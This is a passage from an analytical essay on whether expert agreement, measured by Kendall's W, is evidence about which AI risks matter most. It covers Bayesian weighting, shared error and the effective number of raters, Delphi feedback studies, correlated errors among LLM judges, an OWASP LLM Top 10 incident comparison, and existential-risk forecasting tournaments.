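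By the same theorem, if each expert has only a 40% chance of being right about a pair, the majority of a panel of 101 has a 2% chance. Such a panel would typically split about 60 to 40, as would a panel whose experts each have a 60% chance. A reader therefore cannot tell from the level of agreement whether the experts are better or worse than a coin toss.

Agreement is useful evidence when there is good reason to believe that the experts do better than chance, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much weight to give it. The rule multiplies the odds of a claim by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For an independent expert with a 60% chance of being right, the ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

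All five experts on the panel rank A above F. If the odds were even beforehand and each independent vote multiplies them by 1.5, five votes raise them to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. But only three of the five rank A above B. Two of those votes cancel the two opposing votes, leaving odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%. The panel has a W of 0.858, but its rankings give good evidence only about the two ends of the list and very little about which risk belongs at the top. If all five experts had copied one report, their agreement on A and F would count as a single vote, and the probability that A belongs above F would also be 60%.

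Bayes' rule applies to W itself in the same way. Suppose two explanations for a panel's ranking are equally likely before anyone calculates W. Either the experts are tracking the true order of the risks, or they are tracking a shared source unrelated to that order, such as the amount of press coverage each risk has received. Suppose also that W would exceed 0.7 with probability 0.8 if they were tracking the true order and 0.6 if they were tracking the shared source.

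If the probability of W being above 0.7 is 0.8 when the experts are tracking the truth and 0.6 when they are not, then observing a W above 0.7 gives a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.6, or 1.33. The odds that the experts are tracking the truth rise from 1:1 to 1.33:1, which raises the probability from 50% to only 57%.

W is more helpful for testing a third explanation, that the experts were all guessing independently. In a panel of reasonable size, guessing would almost never produce a W above 0.7. If all three explanations were equally likely at first, a W that high would nearly rule out guessing and raise the probability that the experts are tracking the truth from 33% to 57%. Ruling out guessing accounts for the rise from 33% to 50%. The other 7 points come from a high W being somewhat more likely if the experts are tracking the truth than if they are tracking a shared source, so W does little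 to distinguish between those two explanations.

The result depends heavily on how likely the experts were to agree if they were not tracking the truth. If the shared source had only a 0.1 chance of producing a W above 0.7, observing such a W would raise the probability that the experts are right from 50% to 89%. If the chance were 0.95, the probability would fall to 46%, making the high W slight evidence against them. Such a high chance is quite possible for a difficult question, since people who study it separately may make different mistakes, while people who repeat a single popular account will make the same ones. Determining which case applies to a panel requires finding out where the experts got their views.

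## Shared training, sources and incentives

Experts can make the same mistake without speaking to one another. They may have trained in the same field, read the same reports, joined the panel for similar reasons or worked for similar employers. Adding experts of the same kind then does little to make the pooled ranking more accurate.

### Independent errors

An expert's error on a risk is the difference between the expert's rating and the true value. Two experts' errors are *independent* if learning that one overrated a risk does not change the chance that the other did too. Their ratings can still be closely related, because both are judging the same risks.

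Experts who have not conferred can still make the same errors. Two students who revise from the same misprinted textbook will get the same question wrong, even if they sit the exam in separate rooms. Conversely, two experts who discuss what a category means and then rate it alone may make independent errors. Anonymity in a Delphi study stops experts from deferring to a famous panel member, but it doesn't change what they learned before the study began.

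A *shared error* is a mistake that several raters have in common. It affects a ranking only if it is larger for some risks than for others, as with the bathroom scales that misread only lighter people.

### Two panels with the same W

A simple model splits each rating into three parts:

rating = truth + shared error + private noise

The shared error varies from risk to risk but is the same for every rater, while the private noise varies across both risks and raters. If the three parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of a rater's scores across the risks, and we can describe a panel by each part's share of that total.

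The table compares two imaginary panels of 30 experts.

| | Accurate panel | Misled panel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance from the truth | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Share from shared error | 0 | 0.5 |
| Share from private noise | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Correlation between any two raters | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Correlation of one rater with the truth | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Correlation of the pooled score with the truth | 0.99 | 0.40 |

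Any two raters' ratings reflect both the truth and the shared error, so the correlation between them is the sum of those two shares, 0.6 in both panels. W is therefore also about 0.6 in both.

Averaging the 30 scores for each risk divides the variance of the private noise by 30, from 0.4 to 0.013, and leaves the other two parts unchanged. The variance of the average is 0.613 in both panels. The truth accounts for 0.6 of this (98%) in the accurate panel, but only 0.1 (16%) in the misled panel. The average's correlation with the truth is the square root of that proportion, which is 0.99 for the accurate panel and 0.40 for the misled one.

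Adding more misled experts would hardly raise the correlation. Even an unlimited number would raise it only to 0.41, because their average would still contain all of the error they share.

### The effective number of raters

The *effective number of raters* is how many raters with independent errors would give an average as precise as the actual panel's. If m raters have equally large errors, and r is the correlation between any two raters' errors, then

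effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging m raters divides the error variance by m if their errors are independent, but only by the effective number if their errors are correlated. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, trace the formula to Clemen and Winkler, who published it in 1985 for decision makers who consult several experts.

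| Correlation of errors | 5 raters | 30 raters | 272 raters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 30 | 272 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Thirty raters whose errors correlate at 0.3 count as about three independent raters. A panel the size of the MIT survey would count as only slightly more, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 3.3 here.

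In this formula, r is the correlation between the raters' *errors*. W reflects the correlation between their *rankings*, which combines shared truth with shared error. In the accurate panel, r is 0 and the effective number is 30. In the misled panel, shared error makes up 0.5 of the 0.9 that isn't truth, so r is 0.56 and the effective number is 1.8. Both panels have the same W, so W cannot be used to determine which effective number is right. Mistakenly using the correlation between rankings as r would give 1.6 for both panels, which is far too low for the accurate one.

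Other measures of reliability have the same weakness. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that clustered errors can raise Cronbach's alpha, a common reliability score, so the judge with the highest alpha may not be the most accurate.

Estimating r requires knowing the experts' errors, and therefore the truth, for at least some items. Without that, the best evidence is about how the experts formed their views.

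### Common training and reading

Experts in the same field usually agree a good deal. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast its annual sales of advertising pages. The mean correlation between forecasters was 0.60. Other studies they cite found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. The two imaginary panels have the same correlation as the *Time* forecasters, so we can't tell from that figure alone which panel the forecasters resemble.

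Broomell and Budescu modeled what produces such correlations. In their model, experts look at the same set of cues, such as medical tests or economic indicators. Each expert gives every cue a weight and adds up the weighted cues, with some random error. The correlation between two experts depends on how many cues there are, how strongly the cues correlate with one another, how unequal each expert's weights are, how similar the two experts' weights are, and how much random error they make.

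The correlation between the cues usually matters most. Suppose two experts use eight cues that all correlate with one another at 0.5. One weights the cues in the proportions 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8, and the other reverses these weights, so they have opposite views of which evidence is important. Suppose also that each expert's random error has one-ninth the variance of their weighted sum of the cues. By Broomell and Budescu's formula, their opinions still correlate at 0.85, compared with 0.90 if their weights were identical.

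In a test of the model, 16 people who played fantasy baseball were divided at random into four groups and judged the worth of 40 real players from four or five statistics, without seeing the players' names. Agreement was highest (0.88) in the group whose statistics were most strongly correlated (0.74), and lowest (0.61) in the group whose statistics were least correlated (0.27). But of the two groups in between, the one with less correlated statistics agreed more. The full model, which also used the participants' weights and random errors, predicted agreement in all four groups to within 0.08.

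Experts on AI risk may disagree about which kind of evidence matters most and still give similar rankings if most of their evidence comes from the same few AI companies, incident databases and widely read reports. An expert who cites five documents may be relying on only one if the other four repeat it.

Accurate experts must also agree to some extent, just because they are accurate. Broomell and Budescu's equations imply that two experts who each correlate with the truth at v must correlate with each other at 2v² − 1 or more. This minimum is 0.62 for v = 0.9 but about zero for v = 0.7, so moderately accurate experts need not agree at all. When they do agree closely, something besides their accuracy is probably contributing. In the cases that Broomell and Budescu worked through, the predicted agreement was always at least halfway between this minimum and 1.

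### Seeing other people's answers

A Delphi study adds another source of agreement, because it shows experts what the rest of the panel thinks. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) isolated the effect of this information. They asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. The students worked in groups of twelve, in separate cubicles, and answered each question five times. Between attempts they saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers or nothing, depending on the question. The researchers paid them for accuracy and offered no reward for agreeing.

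When students saw other people's answers, their own answers converged, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. When the group's twelve answers were sorted, the true value was also about one place further from the middle than before. The students still became more confident than those who had not seen other people's answers.

The combined estimate improved slightly, particularly when students saw only the average. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that this happened because of the particular questions asked. Most students guessed too low, but a few enormous guesses made the average too high, so students who saw it raised their low guesses towards the truth. For the murders question, the true figure was 198 and the average first guess was 838.

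People's individual answers can become more accurate even if the group's average answer does not. The squared error of the average equals the individuals' mean squared error minus the variance of their answers. If the variance falls and the error of the average stays the same, the individuals' mean squared error must fall. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports an individual improvement among participants who guessed proportions in groups of six and saw one another's answers between rounds. Their median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then 9.8, on a scale of 0 to 100.

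Suppose every expert in the misled panel sees the average score for each risk and moves halfway towards it. The correlation between raters rises from 0.6 to 0.86, and W rises to about 0.85. Each expert's correlation with the truth improves from 0.32 to 0.38, but the averages do not change, so the pooled score still correlates with the truth at 0.40. If the organisers had set a consensus threshold of 0.7 for W, the panel would now pass it, although its pooled ranking would be the same.

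People may also move towards a group answer that is false. For a master's thesis, *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, Tolon (2005) asked people with a background in mathematics to estimate the areas of irregular shapes, then gave them invented figures presented as the panel's response. Most participants tended to move towards these figures, although they knew enough to reach reasonable answers by themselves. Experts on AI risk have less to check their estimates against than someone looking at a shape, so they might move further, though the experiment did not test that.

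If a group starts with a common bias, feedback about each other's answers can make the bias look like knowledge. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* notes that people usually revise their estimates towards the more common values, so the answers in a biased group cluster more tightly around a wrong value.

Organisers can add to the convergence by rewording the questions. Holey, Feeley and colleagues (2007), in *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, ran a three-round Delphi study in which twelve healthcare students rated eight statements about working in teams. Between rounds, the researchers reworded some statements towards the majority view to bring the panel closer to consensus. Seven of the eight statements had at least one student disagreeing in the first round, but only two did in the third. Some students may have changed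 their minds, but others may have found the new wording easier to accept. Holey and colleagues were studying how to measure consensus and did not test whether the agreed statements were true.

### Who joins, and what they are asked to rate

A panel can also agree because of who is on it, without any member influencing another. Suppose a field has 200 experts, half of whom consider risk A more serious than risk B, while the other half think the reverse. If 30% of the first half accept a survey invitation but only 15% of the second half do, the panel favors A by 30 to 15, even though the field is evenly divided.

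Surveys of AI risk could over-represent worried people, who have more reason to volunteer. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and reviewers also raised it about the 2023 survey of safety practices. Asking panel members to nominate others could also skew the panel if they suggest colleagues with similar training.

Research on video games suggests that a panel's consensus can depend on who is on it. According to the Freethink magazine article *How consensus can undermine science*, scholars disagreed about whether violent games cause aggression, and their age, familiarity with games and attitudes towards young people predicted their opinions. A panel of older scholars who had never played a game might therefore have reached a different consensus from a panel of younger ones who had. The article doesn't establish which group would have been right.

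Raters also share the same list of items. If one category combines several harms while another covers only one, experts may rate the broader one as more serious just because it covers more. Splitting it into three could move all three parts down the ranking, even if no expert had changed their mind. An ambiguous definition can have a similar effect if everyone misreads it in the same way.

A scoring guide, or *rubric*, should reduce disagreement, but it can also introduce a shared error. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares large language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge. Using the same rubrics, the two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human scores. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when their instructions warned them about the kind of over-literal reading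 that the decision model's developer suspected of causing those errors. The paper lists several other possible causes, including unwritten conventions that the human raters followed, similar training and a reluctance to give top marks, but its data were not enough to tell which were responsible.

### Employers, funders and reputation

The way people are paid can affect how they use one another's opinions, although experimental results differ. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* reports the effect in its title. But Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, found little difference between paying people for their own accuracy and paying them for their group's accuracy. Under both schemes, estimates improved after discussion on 12 of 16 questions. The students in Zurich converged even though they had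 nothing to gain from conforming, so people can converge without a financial motive.

These experiments involved small payments for factual questions. Evidence that employers or funders change how experts rank AI risks is much harder to find, and the effects described below are conjecture.

An employee of an AI company might hesitate to give a high rating to a risk that the company is accused of creating. A researcher whose grants pay for work on AI catastrophes might be slow to conclude that catastrophes are unlikely, and one who has built a career on studying present-day discrimination might be slow to conclude that they are likely. Reputation could have a similar effect if experts expect colleagues to think less of them for holding an unusual view. Incentives can influence even honest experts, since people can sincerely come to believe what suits them.

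Such pressures would increase agreement only if they pushed most of the panel's ratings in the same direction. If company employees and academics felt opposite pressures, W would fall, and the errors might partly cancel in the pooled ranking. The worst case is a panel drawn mainly from one kind of employer or funded mainly from one source, because its members may share a bias that no one on the panel has a reason to dispute.

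Comparing the rankings of experts with different employers would be a useful start, but it could not establish whether incentives had biased the ratings. Company employees who rated a risk lower than academics did might be protecting their employer, or they might know about safeguards that outsiders have never seen. They might also have chosen to work at the company because they were already less worried. Any of these explanations would fit the 2023 survey's finding that employees of AI companies supported pausing development less than other respondents did.

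### AI models as raters

Researchers can measure shared error directly in language models by giving hundreds of them the same questions and checking the answers against a key. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one covering 71 models and the other 349. For the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

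In the collection of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the larger collection, whose questions mostly had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. But a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

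Even raters with different training can share errors more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) attributes many shared errors to these tempting answers. In its test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. But a shared error harms a pooled answer equally whether it comes from the raters' training or from the question.

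Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated the effective number for a panel of nine models from seven companies. In the main task, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On 1,000 such items, their errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, so the effective number was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli estimated that models with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94% by voting.

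All nine models agreed on 319 of the items, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more similar, and the effective number of independent models fell to 1.9.

For this task, however, the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable minority readings. Kohli repeated the test on 1,000 questions with fixed answers, where models had to pick the better of two responses. The panel was right 92.7% of the time, but the effective number was still only 2.0, and the best single model did better, at 95.5%. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that comparing judges with a reference set will underestimate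 the shared error if the people who build the set have the same biases as the judges.

Kohli also estimated that ten human annotators have an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 on the language tasks, which is about twice the figure for the models but still well below ten. The human estimate is probably too high, because the annotators' own majority vote set the answer key. Neither figure can be applied to experts on AI risk, who answer different questions and have different training.

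Choosing models from different companies seems an obvious remedy, but it helped little. In Kohli's main test, the mean correlation of errors was about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. The most similar pair came from two rivals, Anthropic and Google. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that helps to explain why. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

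p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. Using one method of reading a model's judgement from its internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them. In the example, those correlations would raise the rate of shared error to 9.8% and 8.2%. The actual rates in the study were 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them. With a second method, pairs from different families did slightly worse. In the example, reducing each model's error rate from 20% to 15% while the correlation stayed at 0.36 would lower the rate of shared error to 6.8%, a bigger improvement than switching to a different family.

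### When shared training is shared knowledge

Experts with the same training may agree because the training was good. Doctors around the world learn from similar textbooks that smoking causes lung cancer, and they are right even though their agreement has a common source. In the model, training can increase the share of truth as well as the share of error.

A low effective number therefore does not mean that a panel is inaccurate. In a panel of 30 well-trained experts, for example, truth might account for 0.7 of the variance in each expert's ratings, shared error for 0.2 and private noise for 0.1. Their errors would correlate at 0.67, so the effective number would be only 1.5, lower than in the misled panel. But their pooled score would correlate with the truth at 0.88, compared with 0.40 for the misled panel. Any one of these experts would do nearly as well alone, with a correlation of 0.84.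 The effective number shows how much a panel gains from its size, which may be little when each rater is already very good.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate language models had more similar errors, even after controlling for company and architecture. As models improve, they stop making many of the mistakes that other models don't make, and their remaining mistakes are more often ones that other good models share. If the same is true of human experts, the best-informed panel could be right about most risks and unanimously wrong about a few.

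Seeing other people's answers can also spread knowledge. In an experiment designed partly in response to the one in Zurich, Gürçay and colleagues asked students at the University of Pennsylvania to estimate 16 quantities twice. Between estimates, some students discussed each question online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten, while the others worked alone. Those who worked alone did not improve significantly on any question. Those in groups improved on 12 of the 16, and on 11 they were more accurate after discussion than the students who worked alone. The median error for the circumference of the Earth, which is 24,901 miles, fell from about 20,000 miles to between 7,000 and 10,000. Many of the groups probably included someone who knew the figure or had a good way to work it out.

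The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Gürçay and colleagues tested the accuracy of individual estimates, which can improve through convergence alone, while Lorenz and colleagues tested the group's combined estimate. The students in Pennsylvania could also explain their answers, whereas those in Zurich saw only numbers.

Feedback seems to improve accuracy more when it includes reasons or facts. In Dalkey, Brown and Cochran's *The Delphi Method, IV* (1970), two groups answered 20 general-knowledge questions, received feedback and could then revise their answers. More detailed feedback about the panel's answers was no better than the median and quartiles alone, but adding a relevant fact to the median and quartiles made the answers significantly more accurate. Gürçay and colleagues cite a 1974 experiment in which a Delphi group that received reasons as well as statistics was more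 accurate than one that received only statistics. They also cite a 1999 review in which Delphi panels usually did better than groups whose members worked independently.

In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that whether influence helped a group depended jointly on its members' first estimates and on how far influence was concentrated in a few people. A respected expert can make a whole panel's ratings more or less accurate, depending on whether that expert is right.

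Delphi studies of AI risk are therefore more likely to spread knowledge if they circulate comments as well as scores. But the experiments all used questions with known answers, so a participant who had the right answer could often show why it was right. That is harder to do for the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and a persuasive argument may spread even if it is wrong.

### Telling shared knowledge from shared error

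Organisers could ask each expert which sources most influenced their ranking, then check whether rankings were more closely correlated among experts who relied on the same sources than among those who did not. If experts with no sources in common agreed almost as closely, shared reading would be unlikely to explain the agreement. If they showed little agreement, the pooled ranking would depend on the quality of a few documents, which the organisers could examine. Including experts from other fields would make this comparison more informative, although the results for language models suggest that raters with different backgrounds can still share many errors.

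Organisers of a Delphi study could randomly split the panel into three groups for the later rounds. One group would see only the panel's scores, another only the arguments, and the third neither. If experts converged as much after seeing scores as after seeing arguments, they would probably be deferring to the majority. A bolder version, following Tolon, would show some experts an altered ranking and tell them about the deception afterwards. Experts relying on solid knowledge should resist the altered ranking.

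Shared errors can sometimes be detected because they produce contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues gave language models pairs of opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, and anyone can see this without knowing which claim is true. A similar check could work for people. A questionnaire might ask for the probability that an AI-assisted cyberattack will kill a million people within five years and, several pages later, for the probability that AI will cause a million deaths in any way. The second probability cannot be lower than the first. If most of the panel gave a lower figure for the second, the organisers could detect this shared error without waiting five years.

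Passing such a check is only weak evidence of accuracy, because people can be consistently wrong. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the models' shared errors, depending on the set of claims. In the rest, at least one model had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no analysis of the verdicts alone can distinguish two models that both made this mistake from two that are both right.

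## Checking expert rankings against outcomes

"The most serious AI risks" could mean the risks that cause harm most often, those that will do the most harm in total, or those that most need attention now. A ranking can be correct in one of these senses and wrong in another, so checking it against outcomes starts with deciding which outcome it was meant to match.

### What a correct ranking would be

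The table compares three risks, using invented figures.

| | Events per year | Damage per event | Expected damage per year | Years left to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot fraud | 10,000 | $20,000 | $200 million | 10 |
| Power cuts caused by AI errors | 0.2 | $2 billion | $400 million | 1 |
| Pandemic engineered with AI's help | 0.0001 | $10 trillion | $1 billion | 5 |

Ranking by frequency puts fraud first and the pandemic last. Ranking by expected damage, which is the number of events multiplied by the damage from each, reverses the order. If urgency means how soon the chance to act runs out, power cuts come first. If one expert ranked by frequency and another by expected damage, their rankings would have a Spearman correlation of −1, even though neither had made a mistake.

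Expected harm is usually the most useful basis for setting priorities, but it is hard to check. The pandemic's rank depends on its probability, which investigators can't establish by counting events, as they could with the frauds. If that probability were 1 in 100,000 a year instead of 1 in 10,000, the expected damage would be $100 million and the pandemic would drop from first place to last.

Comparing different kinds of harm also requires value judgments. Saeri and colleagues, for example, put a global collapse of democracy at the same catastrophic level as more than a million deaths, but acknowledge that the two may not be equally bad. Two people could agree about everything AI had done by 2030 and still disagree about which risk had turned out worst.

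Rankings of responsibility depend on values even more. Saeri and colleagues define responsibility by who can address a risk, who should address it, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. An investigation after an accident could provide evidence of who could have prevented it and whose failure to act allowed it, but no outcome can settle who should have acted, so there is no criterion for checking that part of the ranking.

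### Security experts compared with recorded incidents

Security flaws in AI systems have a public record, so they are one of the few AI risks for which experts' rankings can be compared with events. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a Top 10 of risks for applications built on large language models, which companies use to decide which defences to build and test. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compares the expert vote behind the 2026 list, published that August, with a ranking based on incidents. Lambros and Wilson both help lead the OWASP project, so they were testing their own group's work.

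About 29 practitioners scored 20 candidate risks by importance. The incident ranking used 6,639 records, of which 6,297 came from software vulnerability databases and 342 from a database of news-style summaries of AI harms and controversies. Three language models sorted the records into the 20 categories, and their accuracy varied widely by category. About 93% of the records they filed under prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions that hijack a model) belonged there, but only 13% of those they filed under weaknesses in "vectors and embeddings", the numerical codes that many AI systems use to search documents. Lambros and Wilson then used a statistical model to correct the counts for such errors and estimate a range of plausible ranks for each risk.

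The two rankings had a weighted kappa of 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The result is therefore compatible with no agreement beyond chance and also with a moderate amount. The calculation left out three risks that the incident data could not measure well enough. These five risks differed most:

| Risk | Expert rank | Incident rank (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 (4 to 18) |
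| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 | 16 (6 to 20) |
| Exploitation of tool connections | 7 | 16 (6 to 20) |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 (1 to 5) |
| Weaponised abuse of language models | 17 | 8 (3 to 15) |

Lambros and Wilson suggest a reason for each gap. Companies know about prompt injection and defend against it, so few successful attacks reach the public record. Two other kinds of attack are too new to have produced many reports: memory poisoning, which plants false information in what an AI system remembers between sessions, and attacks through the connections between models and outside tools. Misinformation and weaponised abuse are defined broadly enough to include deepfakes and propaganda, which the voters may not have regarded as weaknesses in a language model itself.

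These explanations are plausible, but they came after the comparison and the incident data do not test them. If the explanation about prompt injection is right, the experts and the incident count could both be correct, because the experts scored importance, whereas the incident ranking estimates how often each kind of problem occurs with existing defences in place. A building with good sprinklers may have few serious fires, but that doesn't make fire a minor risk or justify removing the sprinklers.

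### Faults in the incident record

A count of entries in a vulnerability database has several faults as a check on expert rankings. An entry usually means that somebody found a flaw, whether or not an attacker ever used it. The count also gives a trivial bug the same weight as a disastrous one, and it misses incidents that companies don't disclose.

Sorting the records into categories introduced further errors. According to Lambros and Wilson, the classifier behind the incident ranking put every record into some category, even though about 38% of the records in a hand-checked sample belonged in none. They had no measurements of its precision on the 342 records of AI harms, which supply much of the evidence about misinformation. For 16 of the 20 categories, they did not know how many of these harms the classifier had missed, so they assumed it had found about 1% and multiplied the counts by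 about a hundred. A few news stories could therefore move a category a long way up the ranking.

The explanation for weaponised abuse does not fit the numbers very well either. That category contains 863 records, so at least 521 of them must have come from the vulnerability databases rather than the database of AI harms.

A much higher figure in the study, a Spearman correlation of 0.918, compares the order of the categories produced by the automated sorting with their order in 1,200 records labelled by one human reviewer. It measures how accurately the incidents were ranked and doesn't involve the experts' votes, so it doesn't support the expert ranking. The study also calls the expert ranking "robust" because none of four language models, three of which had already helped to sort the records, did better than the original sorting. But changing the sorting software could not have changed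 the experts' votes, so this test doesn't show that the experts were right either. The reviewer who labelled the 1,200 records was also the project's author, and changed the language models' majority label on 553 of them.

Lambros and Wilson put the two rankings on a common scale and combined them, weighting the vote 0.75 and the incidents 0.25. They chose these weights because the Top 10 is meant to express practitioners' consensus, not because they had measured the vote to be three times as accurate. The vote dominates the result. Prompt injection finished in the top three in 99% of the model's simulations although it ranked 12th by incidents, while misinformation reached the top five in fewer than 5% although it ranked 2nd. The blended list may be a reasonable compromise, but the incidents can't serve as an independent check on it because they were used to produce it.

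### A forecasting tournament on existential risk

The worst AI risks have no incident record, but researchers can ask the same people about those risks and about nearer events, then score the nearer forecasts once the outcomes are known. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts on particular risks or *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years.

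According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

The groups differed most over AI. The median expert in that field put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. The corresponding figures for nuclear war were 0.55% and 0.074%. Both groups ranked AI as the more likely cause of extinction, so W for these two risks would be 1. But their estimates differed seven- or eightfold on each risk, so at least one group's must have been far from correct.

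Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, so some of the gap may come from a general outlook instead of knowledge about AI. Recruitment may also have contributed, since about 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meetup of effective altruists, who pay a lot of attention to existential risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

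### What the scored questions showed

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI progress that then occurred:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
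| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters' forecasts were further from the outcome on every question. If the four outcomes were independent, Bayes' rule would multiply the odds that the experts were the better forecasters of AI progress by about 65. But the outcomes all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so together they provide little more evidence than one question, which would multiply the odds by between 2 and 4.

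The experts' advantage did not extend to the other subjects. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts' forecasts were further off. The experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts may have done better on AI because they understood it better. Or they may have expected faster technological change in general, which was right for AI but wrong for carbon capture.

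The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts by about one standard deviation. Individual forecasters, however, did not beat simple rules predicting that recent trends would continue or that nothing would change.

Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter were not clearly more or less worried than the rest, so the accuracy scores give hardly any reason to prefer either the experts' estimate of 3% or the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%.

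### Forecasts in 2026

Many forecasts made since the tournament have also been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, sometimes by a lot. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

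The research organisation Epoch AI found that median forecasts for the end of 2025 were right or fairly close on four AI benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, a test of hacking skills. Because the errors varied, multiplying every forecast by the same number would not correct them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares its standing panel's answers from summer 2025 and spring 2026. On a scale of technological importance that runs up to 10, superforecasters raised their expectations for AI in 2040 by 0.39 points and experts raised theirs by 0.20. This roughly halved the gap between the two groups.

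In mid-2026, the panel's median expert put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 2%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that this estimate depends heavily on the speed of progress, with medians of 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The survey also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert considered this 62% likely by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%. So superforecasters do not give lower estimates than experts for every kind of AI harm, although this answer is little evidence of whether they have changed their minds on extinction.

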